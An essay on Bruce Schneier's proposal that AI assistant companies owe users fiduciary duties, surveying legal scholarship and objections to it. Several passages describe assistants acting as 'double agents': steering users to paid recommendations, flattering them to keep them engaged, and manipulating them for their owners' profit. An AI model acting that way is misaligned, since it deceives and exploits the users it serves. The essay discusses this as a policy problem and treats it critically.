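# Bruce Schneier's proposal that AI assistants be legal fiduciaries to their users

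## Schneier's argument and how its wording changed

Bruce Schneier is a security technologist who lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and writes widely on surveillance, computer security and AI. He expects people to mistake AI assistants (chatbots and software agents that learn a great deal about their users and act for them) for friends, and the companies behind them to profit from the mistake. One of his remedies is to apply the long-established legal idea of fiduciary duty, so that these companies would owe their users the kind of duty that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client. He has a professional stake in another of his remedies. His biography page, Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*, lists him as chief of security architecture at Inrupt, a company that builds technology for storing personal data.

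A fiduciary is a person or company legally required to act in the interest of someone who has entrusted it with power or information. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article by the American law firm ZwillGen, traces the idea to Roman law and English equity and says it is meant for cases where one person holds significant power over another's wealth, health or rights. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to put the other person's interests first and not to profit at their expense, so a financial adviser who owes it can't quietly steer a client into a fund that pays the adviser a commission. The duty of care requires reasonable competence and diligence, so a trustee who means well but never reads the accounts has breached it. The duty of confidentiality forbids a fiduciary to disclose or exploit what it learned in the relationship.

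Lists of these duties vary. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, counts loyalty, care, good faith and candour as the canonical four. Loyalty matters most for Schneier's proposal. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief on AI agents, describes loyalty in software as acting in users' best interests within the task they have delegated, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest.

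### From trust to fiduciaries

Schneier gave the talk *AI and Trust* at Harvard on 20 September 2023 and published it that November. He starts from the word "trust", which he thinks covers two different things. Interpersonal trust is trust in a person's character and intentions. Social trust is reliance on the predictable behaviour of strangers and organisations, and it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone intends. In his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, Schneier had listed four things that keep people trustworthy: morals, reputation, laws and security technology. In the talk, he says that morals and reputation work between people who know each other and support interpersonal trust, while laws and technology compel strangers to behave and support social trust.

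Schneier illustrates the distinction with everyday examples. A friend or the post office can carry a package across town, but only a service like the post office can grow into FedEx. Driving a taxi used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States, and he credits Uber with changing that by monitoring both driver and passenger and having them rate each other, so that neither has to know anything about the other's character. He grants that social trust has drawbacks, since rules that work at scale mostly take little account of context and carry prejudice with them. In *Bruce Schneier*, an interview for the Prague organisation prg.ai, Bouček (2026) asked why the distinction matters for AI. Schneier answered that it might not matter at all and that he simply finds it an interesting way to think.

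Schneier argued in 2023 that because people use one word for both kinds of trust, they make a "category error" and treat an organisation that provides a service as if it were a friend. Companies encourage the mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. But a corporation has no character to rely on, and in his view it behaves as badly as the law and its reputation allow.

Search engines, social media feeds and shopping sites already exploit this, according to Schneier. He calls them double agents because they seem to work for their users while secretly serving their corporate owners. Google puts paid links at the top of its results, and Amazon sells placement in its listings. He thinks AI assistants will be worse, first because they converse. If a traveller asks a chatbot for a flight and it recommends an airline, that airline may be the best deal, or the AI company may be taking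 a kickback from it, and the traveller can't tell which from the reply. A page of search results would at least show the alternatives, while the chatbot gives a single answer. Schneier raises the same worry about political questions, where the reply might favour the company's own position or that of whichever party paid it most.

His other reason is intimacy. Schneier expects a useful assistant to run all day, learn from everything its user does, notice moods, and serve as therapist and life coach, so it will know more about the user than an email provider or a phone does. He also argues that people will misjudge assistants because we assume things are the same on the inside as on the surface. That assumption works well enough for other people but fails badly for a system that talks like a person and is actually closer to a bureaucracy. He adds that companies chose this human manner and could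 have made assistants look as impersonal as a search engine.

He calls this problem "hidden exploitation" and separates it from other ways that trust in AI can go wrong, such as outright fraud or a confident tone that users mistake for expertise. The distinction matters legally because a duty of loyalty would address hidden exploitation but not an assistant's booking the wrong flight by mistake. That error falls under the duty of care, which Schneier never mentions in the talk.

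He doesn't expect competition to fix any of this, because corporations maximise profit, they already make money from surveillance and manipulation, and customers often have no real alternative. He compares trustworthy AI to safe food and safe aircraft, which people can take for granted because governments impose health and safety codes. He offers this analogy but no evidence that buyers would fail to reward an honest assistant. In January 2026 he softened his position slightly in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, written with Nathan Sanders, a data scientist and his co-author on the book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). He accepted that offering a trustworthy service is one way for a company to stand out, and that AI companies funded by subscriptions will have to earn trust to keep customers paying. Free assistants funded by advertising face little or no such pressure.

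Schneier concludes that government has to act, and that it should regulate the people who control AI. He argues that AI systems have no agency; people build, train and control them, mostly inside for-profit corporations. In his view, a law aimed at the AI itself repeats the category error, and he accuses the European Union of making it. The charge is loose, since the EU's AI Act puts its obligations on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems, though it sorts those obligations by the kind of system. But his focus on the controllers explains why he turns to fiduciary duties, which the law already uses to make doctors trustworthy.

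ZwillGen calls fiduciary duty the code that governs "interpersonal trust", but in Schneier's scheme it belongs with social trust, because courts enforce it. A patient can count on a doctor she has never met to behave, in one respect, as a friend would, without knowing anything about the doctor's character.

### Three versions of one passage

Schneier spent eight short sentences of the 2023 talk on fiduciaries. He said that doctors, lawyers and accountants need extraordinary access to people's information and lives, so they carry extra legal responsibilities to act in their clients' best interests, and "we need the same sort of thing for our data." He acknowledged that the idea of a data fiduciary wasn't new. His 2015 book *Data and Goliath* had already recommended "information fiduciaries", according to *Data and Goliath, Book Review*. That is the law professor Jack Balkin's term for digital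 companies that owe such duties to the people whose data they hold.

The word "data" makes the 2023 proposal narrower than the argument around it. A duty over data governs what a company does with what it knows about someone, but the airline example is about advice. A company could protect a traveller's data perfectly and still take the kickback. Schneier had just said that we need "trustworthy AI controllers", so he may well have meant something broader, but he didn't say so explicitly.

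In a shorter 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, also titled *AI and Trust*, Schneier compares the assistant itself to a doctor, lawyer or accountant, then corrects himself mid-sentence to say that the law should place the duty to serve the user's interests on "the company that controls it". This time he explicitly calls the duty "a fiduciary responsibility", wording that covers the assistant's recommendations as well as the user's data. He also explains more clearly how the duty relates to other regulation. He writes that assistants will need more than regulation alone because they are so intimate, and he proposes the duty in addition to the transparency and safety laws he asks for in the same essay.

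Even this version is only a few sentences long. The only duty it includes is to act in the user's best interest, which amounts to a duty of loyalty, though it doesn't use that term. It also doesn't specify which company "controls" an assistant when one firm, the developer, trains the model and another, the deployer, offers it to users as a product. Stanford HAI would class both as fiduciaries, at least where the stakes are high.

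The fiduciary passage is missing from *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025), a talk from the RSA security conference of 29 April 2025 that *Communications of the ACM* printed that June. The 2025 text keeps the two kinds of trust, the double agents and the airline. In 2023 the fiduciary passage stood between a sentence about trustworthy AI controllers and a sentence introducing public AI models. The 2025 text keeps those two sentences almost word for word, with nothing between them. Schneier gives no reason for the omission.

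He asks instead for more specific measures. He wants laws on AI systems' "behavior as double agents", meaning how much they may spy on their users and when they may manipulate them, and minimum security standards for the computers that AI runs on. Much of the talk is about integrity, the security field's word for assurance that data and computation are correct and that nobody has tampered with them. An assistant can betray its user because its owner profits from the betrayal or because an outsider has hacked it, and a biased answer looks the same either way. A duty of loyalty on the owner would not directly address the hacking.

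Schneier's later wording keeps the aim of loyalty. In 2023 he described trustworthy AI as AI whose goals are understood and that won't secretly betray its user to someone else. In 2025 he added that it "works in your interest", which is close to what a fiduciary promises. But the legal means differ. A statute on when an assistant may manipulate people has to define manipulation in advance, whereas a general duty of loyalty lets courts decide what counts case by case. Schneier doesn't compare the two approaches.

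### What he sets beside the duty

In all three versions, Schneier calls for transparency laws, safety laws, and penalties large enough to change behaviour. In the fuller texts of 2023 and 2025, he says that the transparency laws would cover when a company is using AI, how it trained the system and what biases the system has, and that the safety laws would cover the conditions under which AI and robots may affect the physical world.

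All three also call for public AI models, by which Schneier means models built by government, academia or nonprofits that answer to the public. Corporate models that are free to use or licensed by a government don't qualify, and being open source isn't enough either, because the test is political accountability. In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their book, Schneier and Sanders say they want such models to exist alongside corporate ones and set a standard that companies have to meet. Sanders likened this to a public option in health insurance in *Rewiring Democracy*, an interview with Jacobsen. Their favourite example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data using public computers.

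A public model addresses the kickback problem by removing the profit motive, whereas a fiduciary duty requires a profit-seeking company not to favour itself. A government might still have its own reasons to slant answers about politics. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that a public model could be nationalistic and that people may not trust their own government to run one.

In December 2025 Schneier added a technical remedy. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* proposes keeping each user's personal data in a store separate from the AI systems that draw on it. Many models could read from the store and write to it. The user would decide who can see which parts, and could withdraw permission and check who had used which data. Outsiders, such as a bank considering a loan, would need to be able to verify that the data is accurate. The store would also have to be secure against attackers trying to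 read or alter it, and easy to use for people with no security training.

Schneier has a stake in this remedy, and discloses in the essay that he works on such a system at Inrupt. *Privacy for Agentic AI* (2025), on Schneier on Security, describes the product, an "agentic wallet", and the company's work on it with Visa. His interest doesn't make the idea wrong, but one of his claims for it looks too strong. He writes that an AI can't easily manipulate people who own their data store, because they can see what data it uses and correct it. But in the airline kickback example, the assistant could use an accurate record of someone's travel habits to make the paid suggestion more tempting.

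Separate stores would at least make it easier to leave a disloyal assistant for a better one. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) ask for a legal counterpart, consisting of a federal privacy law and rules that let people move their personal information between AI services.

### Advertising, liability and ownership in 2026

By January 2026 the kickback was less hypothetical, because OpenAI had announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon already showed them in AI products. Schneier and Sanders repeated the airline question in their essay that month and cited a meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials which found AI models as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour. They asked Congress for data rights like Europe's and an agency to enforce them. They also asked governments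 everywhere to invest in public AI, ban AI advertisements for dangerous products such as cigarettes, and require disclosure of paid endorsements. They did not ask for a fiduciary duty. Disclosure would address undisclosed payments, the worst case of a conflict of interest, but a company could still recommend the airline that pays it as long as it disclosed the payment.

In June the two argued in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A German court had just held Google responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries. They also cited a Canadian tribunal that made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had promised, and suggested that companies may owe a "duty of care" for how their chatbots perform. Fiduciary law uses the same phrase, but here it means the ordinary duty not to harm customers through negligence, which a company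 can meet without putting the customer first. The agency argument also conflicts with the 2024 essay. If a shopping assistant is legally the agent of the company that offers it, the company must answer for the assistant's mistakes, but nothing yet obliges the assistant to work for the shopper.

Schneier's wording on who should be held responsible also changed. In June it was the deployer. In November, in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the company that built the model should answer for what it produces, which points to the developer. The developer and deployer are the same company for ChatGPT, but usually not for an airline's chatbot that runs on someone else's model.

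Schneier and Nathan Sanders have also argued for public ownership of AI, which goes further than any fiduciary duty would. Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026) lists a March article urging Canada to build nationalised, public AI, and a June reply to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund holding stock in AI companies. They didn't oppose the plan outright but thought they could improve on it. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed that, if the two companies fail as investments, the government should run their research like the national laboratories and their data centres like public utilities. One benefit they list is that advertisers could never pay to have the models promote particular brands.

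The word "fiduciary" reappeared in two pieces that summer. In July, Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026) summarized privacy scholar Daniel Solove's argument in the *Wall Street Journal* for holding companies accountable instead of relying on people to control their own data. Solove's proposed measures include fiduciary duties. In August, Schneier and Sanders wrote in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that corporations should have a fiduciary responsibility to stakeholders beyond their majority shareholders. This corporate governance proposal would require directors to weigh the interests of more people, and a user of the company's chatbot would be one stakeholder among employees, neighbours and small investors, whereas the 2024 duty was owed to the user alone.

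By then Schneier had other priorities. When Bouček asked him in July which one measure he would put in place worldwide, he chose breaking up the tech monopolies. He also said he had no short answer to what would make an AI system truly trustworthy, and that he was working on a book about it that probably wouldn't appear for years. *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (Schneier 2026), published on 30 November, lists liability for AI companies, breaking up monopolies, taxing and regulating the industry, and public AI. Schneier doubts that even these will get far while money controls politics.

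## The fiduciary law he borrows and whether it fits AI assistants

Schneier says little about why the law treats doctors and lawyers differently from other businesses. Other supporters explain this more fully, and their explanation is the strongest case for his proposal.

### Why the law singles out doctors and lawyers

Most buying and selling happens at arm's length. A car dealer may push whichever model earns him the most, because buyers know he wants to sell and can compare prices or walk away. Fiduciary law bars certain people, such as trustees, from putting their own interests first in this way. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1928 that a trustee must meet "something stricter than the morals of the market place". Daniel Solove quotes the line in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* and argues that fiduciary duties exist to restrain unequal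 power.

A patient is the weaker party in such a relationship. She leaves decisions to her doctor, tells him things she would tell few other people, and can't judge whether his advice is good. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, imagines a physician without fiduciary duties who talks a patient into costly treatments that do nothing for her. She can't tell that the treatments are wrong for her, so her freedom to choose another doctor gives her little protection.

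A contract wouldn't protect a patient, because nobody can write down in advance everything a doctor ought to do. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes fiduciary duties as the legal tool for this situation. Someone who tells an agent to book a decent hotel near the station has left dozens of choices open, and an ordinary seller could pick whichever hotel pays a commission. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that a fiduciary may not exploit gaps or ambiguities in a client's instructions for its own benefit. This lets clients delegate more. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues credit fiduciary duties with letting people trust agents they can barely oversee.

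On delegation, an AI assistant is most like a doctor when it acts for the user as well as giving advice. Stanford HAI gives the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Google followed in May 2026 with Universal Cart, a shopping hub. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes it alongside a protocol that lets agents complete purchases on their own. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that only recommends an airline and leaves the booking to the traveller, but it doesn't fail, since lawyers owe their clients loyalty even when giving advice that the clients are free to ignore.

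AI assistants most resemble traditional fiduciaries in the secrets they hold. Browning (2026) writes in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that therapy and companionship had become the leading use of AI chatbots by 2025, and Solove notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have launched features that analyse a user's medical records. Stanford HAI warns that an agent could also combine data from unrelated tasks to infer things nobody told it, such as cognitive decline, financial distress or someone's immigration status.

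Whether users can check an assistant's work depends on the task. A traveller can look up fares in a few minutes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck is as dependent as any patient. Lange points out that even with easy questions, an assistant that flatters its user to keep him talking may seem helpful in every exchange, and the distortion shows only over months. Users also can't see how the company trained or tested the system.

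Product safety law doesn't cover all of this. ZwillGen observes that a product can be safe and work as intended, yet still put the company's profit ahead of the user's interests.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Solove credits Ian Kerr with first applying fiduciary law to online services, in 2001, and made a similar proposal himself in 2004. Jack Balkin gave the idea its best-known form in a 2014 essay. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), he summarised his argument that online companies resemble professionals in the ways that matter. They keep their operations secret and encourage people to trust them, and their users can't monitor what happens to the information they hand over.

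Balkin also had a constitutional reason for choosing fiduciary law. The First Amendment limits how much American governments can restrict what companies do with information, but it has long allowed rules that stop doctors and lawyers from exploiting what patients and clients tell them. If Facebook owes its users similar duties, the First Amendment would allow such rules for Facebook too.

Balkin meant the theory mainly for social media, but *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* extends it to search engines and many other digital media companies. The duties of care and confidentiality would require a company to secure its users' data and share it only with firms that accept the same obligations. The duty of loyalty would forbid it to manipulate users, which Balkin defines as exploiting their emotional weaknesses and ignorance in ways that benefit the company and harm them. He says Facebook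 breached all three duties in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a researcher's personality quiz gathered data from about 300,000 people and an estimated 87 million of their friends, and a political consultancy used the data to target advertisements.

Balkin concedes that "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer," so the duties would be lighter. He would let companies keep collecting data and selling targeted advertisements, although he admits that this leaves them with a permanent conflict of interest. His theory, like Schneier's 2023 wording, centres on data, so it would cover a chatbot that used someone's fear of flying to sell them a more expensive ticket, but perhaps not a paid recommendation shown to every user.

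Balkin also proposed a voluntary version with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), which asked why Google and Facebook may use people's information in ways that doctors and lawyers may not. Under their plan, which Balkin excerpted in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016), companies could choose to become information fiduciaries, and in return federal law would override a wide range of state and local privacy rules. Unlike Schneier's duty, the plan let companies decline, and those that did would be no worse off than before.

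The idea reached the Senate in December 2018 as the Data Care Act of 2018, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced with 14 other Democrats. In a statement from the Office of Senator Cortez Masto (2018), Schatz compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. The sponsors' summary, in WisPolitics' *U.S. Sen. Baldwin joins colleagues to help protect people's personal data online*, describes a fiduciary duty with three parts:

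- Care: secure data that identifies people, and tell them promptly about breaches involving sensitive information.
- Loyalty: don't use identifying data in ways that harm users.
- Confidentiality: make sure that third parties who receive the data accept the same duties.

This loyalty is weaker than a trustee's. A trustee may not profit at the beneficiary's expense, whereas a company under the bill could profit from identifying data as long as its users came to no harm. The bill died in committee. Schatz tried again with the Data Care Act of 2021, which had 17 co-sponsors but didn't become law either.

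### Why assistants may fit better than platforms did

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), William Marks attributes the failure to Balkin applying sound fiduciary reasoning to the wrong companies. Fiduciary law has always required a relationship with a defined purpose, a real delegation of power, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Social media and search lack these. People scroll through Facebook for many reasons without giving it a job to do, and although it knows a great deal about them, they haven't gone to it for advice as they would to a lawyer.

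Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and Marks argues that this creates the missing features. He adds that an AI system, unlike any earlier technology, can create a fiduciary relationship by itself, through what it says and the trust it builds in conversation. The duty of loyalty he proposes would forbid kickbacks outright, along with self-dealing and the exploitation of emotional reliance. It would cover Schneier's airline example whether or not the assistant used personal data. Companies couldn't use standard terms of service to escape these duties.

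Marks explains the courts' reluctance better than the failure of the Data Care Act. Congress can impose a duty on any company, whether or not the relationship resembles a traditional one, so the bill's failure needs another explanation. Politics is the obvious candidate, but two prominent academics, Khan and Pozen, also criticized the theory in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*.

His argument is also easier to apply to a therapy app than to ChatGPT. A general-purpose assistant has no more of a defined purpose than Facebook does, at least until a user asks it for something. Marks deals with this by placing systems on a spectrum. The case for a duty is strongest for systems that companies deliberately market for traditional fiduciary roles, and weakest for those whose users imagine an authority that the system never claimed. He also accepts that a "doctor bot" isn't a doctor, and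 that users may reasonably expect less of it.

Lange would include general-purpose assistants more readily. He thinks a user has already entered a fiduciary relationship with the company behind an assistant after using it for months and giving it custom instructions and a store of personal history. Erickson argues that a company takes on responsibilities when it designs software to behave like a human adviser. Schneier's complaint that companies chose to make assistants seem human supports the same conclusion.

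### Courts or Congress

Marks thinks courts can start recognising fiduciary relationships involving AI systems now. Judges have long recognised such relationships in new settings by examining the facts of each case. With an AI system, they would look at how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself, and how users rely on it. Solove supports him on the general law, writing in a TeachPrivacy post that it has no fixed list of fiduciary relationships.

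Stanford HAI thinks the common law, which judges build up through their decisions, is unlikely to impose the duty, because shoppers don't directly control what Amazon does. Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, requires the client to have that control over the agent. The software can't be the agent either, because the law treats it as an instrument of whoever is using it. The brief therefore treats agency law as a template and calls for legislation or regulation to create the duty. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would also create it by statute.

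This objection doesn't really answer Marks's argument. Lange points out that trusteeship and agency are fiduciary by legal category, while other relationships become fiduciary through how they develop. Stanford HAI has shown that AI companies probably don't qualify as agents, but Marks's argument doesn't depend on agency, because it is based on the trust that a particular company has invited.

It is uncertain whether judges will agree with him. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams have sued OpenAI, and Courthouse News reports claims including failure to warn and defective design. A court can decide those claims without asking whether OpenAI owed anyone loyalty. But lawyers would naturally choose product liability in a case about deaths, so a lawsuit over a hidden commission would better test whether judges accept his view.

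Such a lawsuit may never come, because when an agent steers someone towards its owner's products, the user can't see it happening and typically loses only a little money, as Stanford HAI points out in its brief. Stanford HAI doubts that private lawsuits alone would hold companies to account, even if Congress gave users a right to sue. That is a bigger problem for Marks than for Stanford HAI, since he relies on courts, which can act only when somebody brings a case. Stanford HAI also wants companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and wants agents to carry verifiable credentials so that regulators can trace an action to the company responsible.

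It models the duty on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US law on workplace pensions. ERISA makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions, so a firm can owe loyalty when it manages a pension fund's investments but not in its other business. Likewise, a company running an AI agent would owe loyalty only while the agent acted for a user, and only within the task the user delegated. Each task also gives a general-purpose assistant the defined purpose it otherwise lacks. Stanford HAI would begin with health care and finance, where companies already balance fiduciary duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders.

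The brief sets out four obligations for developers and deployers:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
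4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas such as financial services.

The ban on steering matters most for Schneier's purposes. According to the brief, disclosure doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a user may never see the options that the agent rejected. An agent that booked an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones would break the rule. But the word "materially" presumably lets a company favour its partner when two hotels are equally good. Marks's ban on kickbacks looks stricter than this rule.

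Companies could also promise loyalty by contract without waiting for a court ruling or an act of Congress, but those most tempted to take kickbacks have the least reason to do so. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* places a contractor model between full fiduciary status and supplying a tool that users operate entirely at their own risk. The Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals* proposes a way to test whether an agent keeps such promises.

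Much of this was still unsettled in June 2026. Marks spoke at *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (2026), a workshop by NYU School of Law and the GliaNet Alliance. Its programme that month listed among its open questions who in an AI supply chain should bear the duties and which institutions should enforce them.

### Which company owes the duty, and when it breaks it

Stanford HAI, Marks and Erickson all put the duty on companies, as Schneier does. The Stanford HAI brief reasons that software has no legal personality and no money, so a court could neither enforce a duty against it nor collect damages from it. Putting the duty on companies also answers the objection that a chatbot is only a tool and tools can't owe loyalty. Erickson replies that a chatbot differs from a hammer because it plays the part of an adviser, and that in any case the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

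Proposals differ on which company should be responsible. Marks chooses the deployer, because it put the system in front of a vulnerable user, while Stanford HAI includes the developer. Suppose a shop runs its assistant on another firm's model and secretly instructs it to favour the shop's own brand. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that such hidden instructions can breach the duty of loyalty when they conflict with what the user asked for, and here the deployer is plainly responsible. But if the developer had trained the preference into the model, the shop might not know about it. Lange would assign duties according to control. Whoever sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in setting them, and whoever monitors and revises the system would owe care and good faith. This gives a usable meaning to Schneier's phrase about the company that "controls" an assistant.

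Lange also explains how a company can wrong its users without harming them. He begins with the company's discretion over things that matter to users, their vulnerability to its choices, and the reliance they build up over time. These don't make the company a fiduciary by themselves, since employers have similar discretion over their staff without being fiduciaries. The company becomes one by undertaking to act in its users' interest, which it can do without a contract by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for its user.

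Once a company has given that undertaking, a duty can cover how it makes decisions as well as how they turn out. Under the duty of care, a company fails its users if it could have detected a pattern of growing harm among them but didn't look, even if it could not have prevented any of the harm. Lange admits that a company can meet this duty only by observing people more closely, and he lets genuine privacy protections limit what the duty requires.

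Lange's argument about loyalty starts with a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because her own interest affected the decision. Lange applies this to the measures companies use to train assistants. Training on signals of real benefit to users creates no conflict. User satisfaction is an imperfect stand-in for benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the measure is misleading and keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. Training an assistant to keep users coming back, or to earn more money from them, is a conflict of interest from the start.

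A fiduciary must remove a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise keep it from influencing their judgment. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, and having outsiders review the training. He doubts this will be enough with current methods, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas an engagement target can shape the assistant's answers directly. If a company can't keep the target from influencing the answers, it has to stop training its assistant that way, even if no user can show harm.

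## Objections: divided loyalties, corporate power and unclear interests

Schneier's talk drew more agreement than criticism. Willison (2023), a software developer, called it a "barnstormer of an essay" and highlighted its call for public AI models and its warning that people trust chatbots because they imitate humans. His note doesn't mention fiduciary duties. *Social vs. Interpersonal Trust and AV Safety* (2023) uses Schneier's two kinds of trust to criticise car companies that want the public to trust a computer driver as if it were a superhuman person.

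The best-known objections respond to Jack Balkin. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized his plan for Facebook, Google and Twitter in 2019, four years before Schneier's talk. Noam Kolt and Ellen Goodman write about AI agents, so their points apply more directly to Schneier's proposal, though they aren't replying to him.

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but can't properly trust it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) answers that trust in a technology usually includes trust in the competence and integrity of the organisation behind it. Schneier would call most of this social trust, but he also thinks that corporations have no integrity. If some do, treating a company as trustworthy isn't always the mistake he says it is. The case for a legal duty still holds, because users can't easily tell which companies deserve trust.

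### Can a company be loyal to its users?

Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, built their objection around Facebook. Its business benefits from addictive behaviour, divisive and sensational posts, and weaker privacy norms. Loyalty to its users would require it to curb the first two and protect privacy better, and each change would threaten its profits. But its directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where the big technology companies incorporate, so they would have to betray the shareholders to be loyal to the users.

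Khan and Pozen considered four ways to resolve the conflict between a company's duty to its users and its directors' duty to shareholders. Directors could put users first, but Delaware law, as they read it, doesn't allow that. Directors could argue that earning users' trust pays in the long run, but the companies had persistently declined to reform themselves, which suggests that their boards don't believe it. Legislators could rewrite corporate law, but Balkin hadn't asked for that. Or the duty to users could apply only when it didn't seriously threaten the company's value, but Khan and Pozen found it unclear what the duty would then be for.

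Advertising makes the problem of divided loyalties worse. In *Symposium*, a summary they wrote for a law blog, Khan and Pozen point out that advertisers are Facebook's only paying customers, so the company has little economic reason to put users first. They couldn't see how to fix this without dismantling Facebook's advertising business, a step Balkin had ruled out.

Tuch gives the main reply on corporate law in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). He argues that Khan and Pozen confuse companies with their directors. Delaware law puts fiduciary duties on directors, and Balkin would put duties on the corporation itself, so each would have only one set of duties. Directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law, so if the law required Facebook to be loyal to users, its directors would have to see that it complied. A director who knowingly let the company break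 its obligations could be personally liable, even if the breach made money.

Tuch cites as evidence the finance industry, where Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, both Delaware corporations, act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion under this arrangement at the end of 2020. According to Tuch, no court, policymaker or commentator in that industry has even identified the conflict that Khan and Pozen describe.

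Tuch has the stronger legal argument, and his reply applies equally to an AI company because Schneier also puts the duty on the company. ZwillGen makes the mistake Tuch criticizes when it writes that AI developers owe duties to shareholders.

Tuch's reply assumes that directors fear liability. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, doubts that they have much to fear. Courts rarely second-guess directors who took minimal steps to inform themselves, disclosure excuses most conflicts of interest, and companies insure their directors against lawsuits. She cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Her evidence concerns the duties that directors owe to companies and shareholders, whereas users could sue the company itself, and she accepts that fiduciary law is probably effective in other areas. But the Volkswagen case shows that a company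 may cheat when it expects not to be caught, and a commission on a chatbot's recommendation would be easier to hide than a car's emissions.

Balkin restated his theory in a 2020 essay, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (abstract reprinted in *Fiduciaries*, 2020). In a passage Tuch quotes, the essay applies the model to every business that collects information from users in return for services, whether or not the users pay a subscription. Balkin had already made a concession on corporate law, a larger one than he needed to make if Tuch is right. Khan and Pozen reported from conversations with him that he now assumed the law would have to curtail directors' duties to shareholders in important respects.

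On incentives, Tuch replies that self-interest is the reason to impose fiduciary duties, since nobody needs protection from an adviser with nothing to gain. He accepts that a strict duty might cut off some of a company's income, and says this might be desirable. This is a persuasive defence of a strict duty, but not of Balkin's milder one, which would leave targeted advertising in place. Schneier can accept Tuch's conclusion more easily because he never promised to protect advertising revenue.

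The objection applies only in part to an assistant funded by subscriptions. Its users are paying customers, so the company has a reason to please them that Facebook lacks. But the company could still charge a traveller $20 a month and also take a commission from the airline. It also wants subscribers to renew, and Lange counts training an assistant to retain users as a conflict of interest. He notes that flattery can arise under any revenue model when companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Subscribers would therefore still need the company to owe them a duty of loyalty, though obeying it would cost the company less than it would cost Facebook.

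Some conflicts of interest remain no matter who pays. Erickson gives the example of someone asking Grok about its owner, Elon Musk. He says the chatbot should warn the user that it is unlikely to be neutral. If a conflict could do the user enough harm, the chatbot could decline to answer and explain why.

Khan and Pozen gave two other reasons for thinking Facebook is unlike a doctor, but both are much weaker when applied to assistants. They said that Facebook provides access to a communications network instead of expert judgment about an individual's case, and that it doesn't need large amounts of personal data to do so. An assistant that advises someone about a contract or a rash does provide individual judgment, and needs the details to do so. Their point about consent applies better to assistants. In traditional fiduciary relationships the client understands and approves the core terms,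 but surveys found that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests. Similarly, a traveller using an assistant can't have agreed to a commission they don't know about.

### Would the duty displace stronger measures?

Even if companies could be loyal to their users, Khan and Pozen would still worry about corporate power. They think much of the harm comes from Facebook's business model combined with its market dominance, and a duty of loyalty would not reduce that dominance. They fear that the fiduciary idea encourages "enervating complacency" about that power and leads people to give up too early on stronger regulation. Khan has argued elsewhere for separating platforms from the other businesses they own, much as Congress separated commercial from investment banks in the 1930s.

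The best evidence for this fear is a bargain that Balkin himself proposed with Jonathan Zittrain. It was designed so that the duty would displace many state and local privacy rules for companies that accepted it.

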